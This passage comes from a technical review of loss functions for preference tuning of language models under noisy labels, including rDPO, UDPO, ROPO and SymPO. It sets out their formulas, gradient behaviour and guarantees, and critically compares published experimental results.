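(1 − ε) g(m) + ε g(−m) = f(m).

The solution is

g(m) = [(1 − ε) f(m) − ε f(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) = log(1 + e^(−m)) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The loss is convex and unbiased, but it has no lower bound because its linear term keeps decreasing as the margin grows. Its steepest slope is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.33 at ε = 20% and 3 at ε = 40%. The table compares gradient weights at ε = 20%.

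| Loss | m = +5 | m = 0 | m = −5 | Best margin when all labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.99 | no limit |
| cDPO | 0.19 (downwards) | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.33 | no limit |
| Likelihood | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.02 | no limit |

rDPO therefore makes each flipped label pull harder than it does under plain DPO, and it relies on correct labels to cancel the damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 200 flipped labels, the correct labels had a combined weight of 5.4 under the logistic loss and the flipped ones 199. Under rDPO, the totals are 272 and 265. The difference, 6.7, is exactly the push that 1,000 clean labels would give.

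The rDPO loss is a noisy estimate of the clean loss because it cancels two large numbers to leave a small one. A variance formula in Chowdhury and colleagues implies that, on a pair with a known correct answer, the rDPO loss has a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε). At a margin of m = 5, this is 3.3 for ε = 20% and 12.2 for ε = 40%, while the clean loss is 0.007.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

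Suppose the true flip rate is ε but rDPO uses an estimate ε̂. The expected loss is then the clean logistic loss plus

(ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂) × the average margin,

with margins measured against the correct labels. If the estimate is too low, some of the original bias remains. With a true rate of 20% and an estimate of 10%, the fitted probability for the 95% pair is 84%, compared with 77% under DPO.

If the estimate is too high, the extra term rewards large margins. If q is the observed share of labels that favour A, the best margin satisfies

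σ(m) = (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂).

This has no finite solution once q reaches 1 − ε̂. At ε̂ = 20%, a pair with a true 80–20 split and no flipped labels has an infinite best margin. With only one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so a model that could fit every pair separately could keep lowering the rDPO loss indefinitely, even with the correct flip rate. A wrong estimate does less harm to the ordering of the responses than to the margin. If the model can fit each pair separately and has enough labels, it still prefers the better response as long as the true flip rate and the estimate are both below one half.

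Chowdhury and colleagues tuned the flip rate on Anthropic's dialogue data by trying 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and kept 10% because it gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. That is well below the estimates of about 25% for this dataset, but the held-out labels contain errors too, so the best setting need not be the true rate.

Some reinforcement learning corrections are less sensitive than rDPO to errors in the estimated flip rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects a noisy binary reward by subtracting one estimated flip rate and dividing by a constant that depends on both rates. An error in the rates shifts and rescales the reward, and in the paper's bound it only multiplies a normalising factor. In rDPO, an error changes the relative weight of the loss's curved and linear terms, which moves the minimum.

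*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that even the correct average noise rate does not identify which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with an estimate of 50% has no gradient, and a higher estimate reverses its update. The method can correct individual labels, but only if it can predict which ones are wrong.

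### What rDPO guarantees

Chowdhury and colleagues bound how much less reward the rDPO policy earns, on average, than the ideal policy of penalised RLHF. With n pairs and d policy parameters, the gap is at most of order

√κ/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

κ measures how poorly the reference model's responses cover the features that matter, and γ is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss over the allowed margins. The result assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, uniform flips at a known rate below one half, and bounded rewards and parameters. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that its log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features apart from a normalising term, and that the sampled pairs cover every direction in feature space.

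Noise multiplies the bound on rDPO's gap by 1/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same gap as with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The factor 1/γ can matter more, because rDPO has the same weak curvature at large margins as the logistic loss. For neural policies, the corresponding bound on parameter error does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

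Chowdhury and colleagues also tested rDPO on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs with clear differences in reward and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. It was 0.88 for DPO on noisy labels, 0.83 for cDPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.90 for SLiC. Applying the same correction when training a reward model for reinforcement learning raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

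These conditions suit rDPO because the flips are uniform and the rate is known. The policy also had little chance to memorise labels, since with 16 pairs per step it trained on each pair less than twice. On Anthropic's data, where the errors are natural, the advantage was smaller. Training Llama-2-7B raised the win rate over its starting point by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO. But cDPO used the 10% rate that had worked best for rDPO, so the comparison may understate how well cDPO can perform.

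### Guarding against the worst case

A flip rate describes random errors. Distributionally robust methods instead choose a range of plausible label distributions and minimise the loss under the worst of them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the preference probability alone, in a method called DPO-PRO.

DPO-PRO starts from a soft score q, an estimate of the probability that A beats B. It allows the true probability p to be anywhere that satisfies (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q), a limit based on the chi-squared divergence, where ρ sets the size of the range. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at an end of the range:

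p = q ± √(ρq(1 − q)), cut off at 0 and 1.

The sign contradicts the model's current preference. Before the cut-off applies, this adds a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) × |m| to the ordinary loss. The resulting loss is convex in the margin because it is the maximum of several convex functions.

The penalty has a corner at zero, so it can hold a margin at exactly zero. With ρ = 0.1, every pair with q between 35% and 65% has a best margin of zero, and a pair with q = 80% has a best margin of 0.72 instead of 1.39. Like cDPO, DPO-PRO makes the policy more cautious and does not recover the clean probability. It also has no effect on ordinary binary labels, because the penalty is zero when q is 0 or 1, so users need several votes per pair, scores from a reward model, or smoothed labels.

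Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, using preference probabilities from a reward model. To simulate flipped labels, they mixed each probability with its complement. The table gives the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the dataset's preferred one. Dr. DPO is another distributionally robust variant.

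| Method | No flips | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper states that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level, but both baselines did better at 30% noise. Its lead at 60% is weak evidence of robustness because, at that rate, the training signal favours the wrong response on every pair, which gives an advantage to any method that learns less from the data.

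In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating calls in a maternal health programme. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons against the dataset's reward functions, and DPO won 45.0%. With no added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. There is no obvious reason why noisier labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so these figures may largely reflect variation between runs.

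Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the worst-case approach to rankings of K responses. They use the Plackett–Luce model, which generates a ranking by choosing the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any others, a limit on total variation distance. The robust loss is therefore

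(1 − ρ) × loss on the observed ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking.

The worst of the K! possible rankings lists the responses from the model's lowest score to its highest, so finding it only requires a sort. For two responses, the loss reduces to log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ max(0, m). The second term is cDPO's penalty applied only to positive margins. A label that contradicts the model's ranking keeps its full logistic weight, so the method limits the model's confidence but not the influence of wrong labels.

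The objective is convex in the policy's parameters when the lists of responses are fixed and the policy is log-linear. Wu and colleagues prove that stochastic subgradient descent then gets within δ of the lowest loss using on the order of 1/δ² samples. If the current policy generates the lists, as in online training, the objective is only weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic makes it convex. The algorithm is then guaranteed only to find an approximate stationary point, which need not be a good minimum.

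In tests on UltraFeedback, Wu and colleagues measured rank correlation with clean held-out rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. With Qwen3-8B and clean training data, the ordinary listwise loss scored 0.362 and the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 scored 0.347. When every training ranking had a worse response promoted to first place, the ordinary loss scored 0.103 and the robust loss 0.146. Doubling ρ to 0.10 lowered the robust score to 0.076, so the benefit was sensitive to the choice of ρ. Swapping near-ties instead barely changed the results.

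### Stopping before the noise matters

Uncorrected convex losses may also tolerate a lot of random noise if training stops early. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) gives a guarantee for DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of gradient steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

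The theorem assumes single-token responses and prompts that form two clusters with opposite correct answers. The model's internal representations of the prompts lie on a sphere, where each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a normal distribution. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is, with high probability, at most a constant times

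exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))).

Here d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. This γ is unrelated to the one in the rDPO bound. For d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponential is about 0.002 at γ = 1/8 and negligible at γ = 1. The flip rate ε does not appear in the bound, but it must be below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The required N grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as for rDPO.

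It makes sense that the three losses share one guarantee, because all are nearly symmetric while margins are small. rDPO therefore has little bias to correct early in training. The film review results are consistent with this. DPO's mean reward on noisy labels was 0.93 after 200 steps, before it had seen a third of the pairs, and was lower at every later checkpoint. However, the theorem covers only the ordering of pairs, whereas the bound for rDPO covers the reward the policy earns.

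Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements that express particular traits. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaged ten runs. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a willingness to make acausal trades than for a desire to remove safety precautions. The two groups' average representations were 18.3 units apart for the first trait and 5.1 for the second. They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a robust method if it is small. Their task, choosing between two fixed answers, is much simpler than comparing long responses, and they did not test whether noise-corrected losses follow the same pattern.

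### Returning to the likelihood

Wang, Liu and colleagues give up convexity. They substitute their formula for the true odds into DPO and obtain the Unbiased DPO (UDPO) loss,

−log((e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)).

This is the likelihood loss plus the constant log(1 − ε). Chowdhury and colleagues rejected the likelihood loss because its expected value differs from the clean DPO loss. But it is still minimized at the correct margin, which for any one pair is the same as rDPO's. Unlike rDPO, it is bounded, and its gradient weight shrinks on labels the model strongly contradicts.

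Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that UDPO still finds the right solution when the assumed flip rate is too high, and they list this as an advantage over rDPO. The proof assumes that one response in each pair is certain to win a clean comparison, so an infinite margin is correct. For a pair on which careful judges split 80–20, assuming 20% flips when there are none makes the best margin infinite under both UDPO and rDPO. The two methods still differ in practice because the UDPO loss levels off at zero, while the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

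They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and tuned each method's settings. GPT-5 compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference tuning. The table gives win rates by the share of labels they flipped, in addition to any errors already in the data.

| Method | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
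| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The convex rDPO loss achieved most of UDPO's improvement over DPO, with an average gain of 13.3 points across the six settings, compared with 14.5 for UDPO. The gap was wider with Qwen-3-1.7B, where rDPO gained 8.6 points and UDPO gained 13.5. Not all of the improvement comes from correcting noise, since IPO, which makes no correction, beat DPO by 14 points on TL;DR with no added label flips.

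The correction helped much less in reward models. Wang, Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 20 responses from Llama-3.2-3B. The average win rate was 75.5% with the logistic loss, 75.7% with either the cDPO or the rDPO correction, and 79.4% with the likelihood loss.

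## Sigmoid and ramp losses in preference tuning

The likelihood loss limits the influence of a wrong label, but it requires an estimate of the flip rate. Symmetric losses such as the sigmoid and the ramp don't need this estimate, because random flips at any rate below one half do not change how they rank models. Two methods use symmetric losses for preference tuning. Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), from Liang and colleagues, adds a sigmoid term to the DPO loss and also filters the data. Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO) replaces the DPO loss with a symmetric one.

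### ROPO's gradient weight

Liang and colleagues designed the gradient weight first and derived the loss from it. DPO's weight is σ(−m), which rises towards 1 as the model contradicts a label more strongly. ROPO multiplies it by a factor that shrinks on contradicted pairs:

w(m) = 4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m)).

The fraction in front sets the highest weight to 1. The user chooses α, which is at least 1, and a larger value discounts contradicted pairs more. At α = 14, the default, the weight peaks at a margin of −0.14. Integrating it gives the loss:

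f(m) = 4α/(1 + α)² · [log(1 + e^(−m)) + ασ(−m)].

This is the DPO loss plus α times the sigmoid loss, multiplied by a constant. It is convex at α = 1 and non-convex at any larger value.

| Loss | m = +5 | m = 0 | m = −5 | m = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | 0.023 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| ROPO, α = 30 | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
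| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 |

As the margin falls, the sigmoid term's gradient goes to zero and the logistic term's levels off at a weight of 4α/(1 + α)², so ROPO's loss is neither bounded nor redescending. At α = 14, a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts gets a quarter of the gradient weight of a pair on which the model is undecided, compared with twice the weight under DPO.

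That residual has a large effect in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 200 of them flipped, with a model that favours the truly better response by 5 on every pair. The flipped labels supply 73% of the total weight under ROPO's loss at α = 14, compared with 97% under the logistic loss and 20% under the sigmoid loss.

The residual also lets training correct the model when it misranks a correctly labeled pair, even an unusual one. If gradient descent acts directly on one margin, raising it from −20 to 0 takes 71 units of time under ROPO's loss, compared with 21 under the logistic loss and 485 million under the sigmoid loss.

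Liang and colleagues give two other reasons for keeping the logistic term. Heavier weights on contradicted pairs may help when the data are clean, and the "softer" preferences that the logistic loss produces might avoid discrimination against minorities. The second reason relies on the logistic term because, unlike the sigmoid loss, it gives each pair a finite best margin. If 80% of labels favour one response, the best margin is 3.81 at α = 14, compared with 1.39 under DPO. A larger majority always gives a larger best margin, so the loss keeps some information about preference strength.

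A drawback is that random flips still move the minimum. If careful judges prefer a response 95% of the time, flipping 20% of labels lowers the margin that minimizes the loss from 5.60 to 3.56. Liang and colleagues prove that the sigmoid term alone is noise-tolerant, meaning that flipping fewer than 50% of labels does not change the preference probability at its minimum, but the proof does not extend to the combined loss they train with.

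### Filtering and resampling

ROPO also removes pairs. Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and minimise the weighted loss over both the model and the weights, which must sum to 1 − ρ times the number of pairs. They prove that the best weights are 0 for the pairs with the highest losses and 1 for the rest. Training therefore alternates between fitting the model to the retained pairs and reselecting which pairs to retain. They recommend removing 20% of the data.

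If both steps are carried out exactly, neither can raise the weighted loss, so the loss must converge. The procedure may still miss the best model or remove the wrong pairs. In practice, stochastic gradient descent may not lower the loss at every update, and ROPO adds new pairs during training, which changes the objective.

The new pairs compensate for discarded prompts. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because its responses are mislabeled. For each discarded pair, the current model writes three new responses. ROPO pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss out of the six.

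Selecting for low loss favours labels that match the model's existing preferences, which makes absurd labels less likely but limits what the model can learn. The assumption that the original response is better becomes less plausible as the model improves. If both original responses are poor, every candidate label could be wrong.

### Telling flipped pairs from clean ones

Filtering works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones before training is complete. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss makes this difficult. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and careful judges would prefer the better response 60% of the time in each of two pairs. A fully trained DPO model then gives the better response a probability of 54%. If one pair's label is correct and the other's is flipped, the model gives the first label a probability of 54% and the second 46%. To guarantee that the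 flipped pair has the higher loss, the model's estimate for each pair must be within 4 percentage points of its fully trained value. In general, the allowed error is

(1 − 2ε)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)/2,

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of careful judges who prefer the better response in each pair. The sigmoid loss would drive both probabilities to 100%, so the allowed error is 50 points.

In this example, both conditions only require the model to be closer to its target than it was before training, so they differ less than they appear to. Before training, every margin is zero and every estimate is 50%, which is 4 points from DPO's target and 50 points from the sigmoid loss's target.

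For any given model, filtering by either loss also flags the same pairs, because both losses fall as the margin rises and therefore sort the pairs in the same order. Sorting by ROPO's combined loss gives this order too. If filtering works better with ROPO, it must be because training with the sigmoid term produces a model whose margins separate the pairs better.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the summarisation dataset TL;DR. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest losses, about 60% had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with 34% under DPO. The gap in loss between flipped and clean pairs narrowed during DPO training, which would be expected if the model was memorising labels. Even under ROPO, about 40% of the pairs that the filter would remove had labels that nobody had flipped, although some of those labels may have been wrong from the start.

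### Results for ROPO

The main experiments used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and three datasets. GPT-4 had labeled the two instruction datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and people had labeled TL;DR, a summarization dataset. GPT-4 also judged the results. It compared the responses of models trained on the instruction datasets with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on 805 prompts. For models trained on TL;DR, it compared their summaries with the human-preferred ones on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates by the share of labels that the researchers flipped.

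| Model and dataset | DPO, 0% | DPO, 40% | rDPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 87.7% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8% | 65.8% | 66.3% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| Mistral, TL;DR | 63.0% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama, Alpaca | 51.1% | 44.7% | 49.9% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
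| Llama, TL;DR | 56.8% | 35.2% | 46.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped, ROPO lost at most 3.4 points, while DPO lost between 4 and 22. ROPO also led on TL;DR with no labels flipped, by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama. Liang and colleagues attribute such leads to errors already in the data. But ROPO also trains on pairs that include the model's own responses, which could help even if every label were correct.

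When Mistral was trained on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, longer training helped ROPO but hurt DPO. ROPO's win rate rose from 68.8% after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 77.8% after three, while DPO's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. The 12-point gap after one epoch probably comes more from the loss than from the filter, which works only once the model is partly trained.

Only one experiment separates the parts of the method. It used Mistral on UltraFeedback and added them one at a time.

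| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and resampling | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but the loss contributed more whenever they flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. With no added flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, and resampling made up the difference. That comparison is not quite equivalent, because DPO's 90.6% is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, which another group trained. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 87% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

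Changing α between 6 and 30 had little effect, though smaller values did better on dialogue and larger ones on summarisation. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is the more objective task and therefore more sensitive to wrong labels.

The cDPO baseline may be faulty. The paper's formula for it reverses the weights, putting ε on the observed label and 1 − ε on its opposite. A model trained with that formula would learn to favour the response labelled worse. For Mistral on UltraFeedback with no added label flips, cDPO scored 76.3%, 14 points below DPO. In some other settings it matched or beat DPO, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

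### From a symmetric loss to a better policy

The SymPO method in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric loss f and leaves the rest of DPO unchanged. It minimises E[f(m)], where m is the DPO margin. In the experiments, f is either the sigmoid loss σ(−m) or the ramp loss max(0, min(1, ½ − m/2)). The method needs neither a flip rate nor a filter.

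The guarantee relies on the symmetric identity, which implies that uniform label flips don't change the best reward function. Both losses are also classification-calibrated, so if the model can represent any reward function and the data cover every pair of responses, the best reward function orders each pair as the majority of clean labels would. If the majority always favours the response with the higher true reward, the learned reward is rank-preserving, meaning it puts all responses in the right order, though its values can still be wrong.

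The last step shows that the right order is enough to improve the policy. Let r* be the true reward. For each response, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference. The average true reward then changes by

E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] = Cov_ref(r*, π/π_ref),

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the reference model. In standard RLHF, the ratio π/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β), so it rises with the learned reward r. If r is rank-preserving, better responses have higher ratios, and the covariance is positive unless all responses are equally good. In DPO and SymPO, β log(π/π_ref) serves as the learned reward, so the same argument applies directly.

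This guarantees an improvement, but not how large it is. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. A policy with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raises the average reward from 1 to 1.33. Ratios of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 have the same order but raise it by less than 0.01.

The argument also applies to DPO, because any calibrated loss is robust to random label flips if the model can fit every pair. A symmetric loss has a theoretical advantage only when the model cannot. In that case, flips still don't change its minimiser, but the minimiser may rank some pairs wrongly even with clean labels, and the guarantee of improvement no longer applies.

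With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss would not keep the policy near the reference. The loss is lowest at infinite margins, so the ideal policy gives all its probability to the top-ranked response, whatever the value of β. In practice, the length of training and the learning rate determine how far the policy moves. The ramp loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum at any margin of 1 or more.

### Noise that depends on the label

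Nishimori and colleagues use the reduction described earlier to extend the guarantee beyond uniform flips. If labels flip at rate ε₊ when the first response is better and at rate ε₋ when the second is, then by their lemma the noise is equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate. In the journal abstract, they write a little more loosely that such noise can be "effectively treated as symmetric noise".

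The proof swaps the two responses in a random half of the pairs and reverses those pairs' labels to match. This doesn't change the loss, because the margin is between the same two responses either way. After the swaps, the first response is better half the time, and the average flip rate is the same whichever response is better. The proof then treats the noise as uniform.

This last step does not follow, because both groups can have the same average error rate without every pair having that rate. The swaps hide which pairs came from the noisier group, but those pairs are still mislabeled more often.

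The algebra shows when the gap matters. Let π₊ be the share of pairs in which the first response is better, and let L₊ and L₋ be the model's average losses on the two groups, measured against the correct labels. For a symmetric loss with f(m) + f(−m) = K, the expected loss on noisy labels is

π₊(1 − 2ε₊)L₊ + (1 − π₊)(1 − 2ε₋)L₋ + a constant.

Uniform noise at the average rate would give both groups the same factor. The difference between the two expressions is

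2π₊(1 − π₊)(ε₋ − ε₊)(L₊ − L₋).

It is zero for every model if the two flip rates are equal or if correctly oriented margins have the same distribution in both groups. Random ordering ensures the second condition when errors depend only on position.

An annotator's bias towards one model's outputs is different. Suppose every pair compares a response from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3, and GPT-4's is better in 80% of pairs. The annotator labels all of those correctly but gets 40% of the rest wrong, so the average flip rate is 8%. One reward model always prefers GPT-4's response. Another is right on 85% of the pairs where GPT-4 is better and on all the pairs where GPT-3 is better. The table gives their error rates. The error rate is the average of the 0-1 loss, which is symmetric, so the lemma should apply to it.

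| | Clean labels | Uniform 8% flips | Biased annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers GPT-4 | 20% | 24.8% | 12% |
| Judges each pair | 12% | 18.1% | 20% |

The second model stays ahead under uniform flips but falls behind the first under the biased annotator's labels. Random ordering would not change this, so the lemma fails for the kind of bias that Nishimori and colleagues use to motivate it. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would still rank both groups correctly, since both flip rates are below one half, but this would also be true under the logistic loss.

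### SymPO on handwritten digits

In tests from 2025, Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image's true reward was its digit, and they drew the preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model, so a 2 beat a 1 in 73% of comparisons. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

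| Labels flipped | Ramp | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| 40% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the ramp loss was 12.5 points ahead of the logistic loss, a gap far larger than the standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.4 points. The ramp and sigmoid losses were also slightly ahead with no added flips. If all digits are equally common, the smaller digit wins about 9% of pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, so even the "clean" labels contained errors.

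These conditions favour a bounded loss because the flips are uniform and 100 epochs give a network plenty of time to memorise wrong labels under the logistic loss. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but with no added flips it was 14 points behind the ramp loss, which fits the earlier finding that a loss can resist noise and still be inaccurate.

### SymPO on language models

The language model tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. After supervised training on the preferred responses, the researchers trained the model with each method for one epoch, using β = 0.1 and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with reference responses on 1,024 prompts. The researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, and used ROPO's loss at α = 14 without its filtering or resampling. The table gives mean win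 rates in percent, with standard deviations over ten rounds of generating responses.

| Method | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 1.4 | 79.6 ± 1.1 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 55.5 ± 1.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 1.8 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.2 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 1.1 | 54.4 ± 1.1 |
| rDPO | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 81.6 ± 1.4 | 79.7 ± 1.5 | 60.4 ± 1.4 | 58.1 ± 1.3 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
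| ROPO's loss | 86.3 ± 0.8 | 83.6 ± 1.1 | 81.2 ± 1.4 | 62.9 ± 1.9 | 62.8 ± 1.0 | 58.4 ± 0.9 |
| Ramp | 85.5 ± 1.1 | 85.1 ± 1.3 | 79.7 ± 1.6 | 61.2 ± 1.3 | 62.1 ± 1.7 | 59.5 ± 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 63.3 ± 1.0 | 63.5 ± 1.4 | 60.7 ± 1.3 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. It also led by 1.3 and 3.0 points with no added flips, so at least half of each lead may have causes other than robustness to the added flips. Tuning is one possible cause, because all the methods shared a single β, and β mattered more than the choice of loss in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

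The ramp loss, which did best on digits, was no better than DPO on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. Its sample code uses ½ − m instead of ½ − m/2, which has the same effect as doubling β. If the experiments used that code, the ramp loss had a different effective β from the other methods.

Both groups tested ROPO's loss on its own. Nishimori and colleagues found that it gained 1.6 points over DPO on HH-RLHF and 2.9 on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, close to the 3.7 points that Liang and colleagues found with Mistral. The sigmoid loss clearly beat it only on UltraFeedback at high flip rates. In the journal abstract, Nishimori and colleagues call SymPO's performance "competitive or higher" than that of existing robust methods when noise is high, which is a fair summary of these figures.

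The result for rDPO is harder to explain. It was given the true flip rate, yet it never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues measured an average gain of 13 points with a model of the same size. Nishimori and colleagues' formula for rDPO adds the correction term where it should subtract it, which turns the loss into a rescaled cDPO. rDPO and cDPO scored within 1.3 points of each other in every setting, so we cannot tell from the results whether the code had the same error. The formula for cDPO has the same reversed weights as in Liang and colleagues' work, but this is probably a misprint, because with ε = 0 the formula would train the model purely on reversed labels, and cDPO scored almost the same as DPO.

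The standard deviations reflect only the randomness in generating responses. A second training run or a different random choice of flipped labels could shift a method's average by more than these standard deviations. Liang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

Both sets of experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a bounded loss would be more useful or less useful for larger models. A larger model might memorise more wrong labels, which would make a bounded loss more useful, or it might learn the right pattern so quickly that few flipped labels affect it.

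Flipping labels at random also creates the one kind of noise that symmetric losses are proven to resist. Results without added flips are a better guide to natural errors, and in those results, changing only the loss produced small gains or none. ROPO's loss scored 1.4 points below DPO with Mistral and 1.8 to 2.6 points above it with Llama-3.2-3B. Liang and colleagues added four "practical noise settings" to the version of ROPO published in 2025 and reported that the full method beat all baselines in each.

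The use of AI judges limits what we can conclude from the win rates. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback data, and GPT-4 or the smaller, related GPT-4o-mini judged the results, so a model may score well by learning GPT-4's mistaken preferences. On HH-RLHF, the judge was asked only which response was more helpful. For a prompt like the one requesting a singer's home address, the judge could favour the response that supplies it. If a bounded loss made the model ignore the few labels that favour refusing, the judge might count the change as an improvement.

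## Losses that discount comparisons the model finds implausible

The sigmoid loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, but this is a by-product of its symmetry. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* introduces Hölder-DPO, which is designed to have this effect. It multiplies each pair's DPO gradient weight by σ(m)^γ, where σ(m) is the probability the model gives to the observed label and γ is positive. The method then uses the same probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong, and which ones.

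### Replacing the KL divergence

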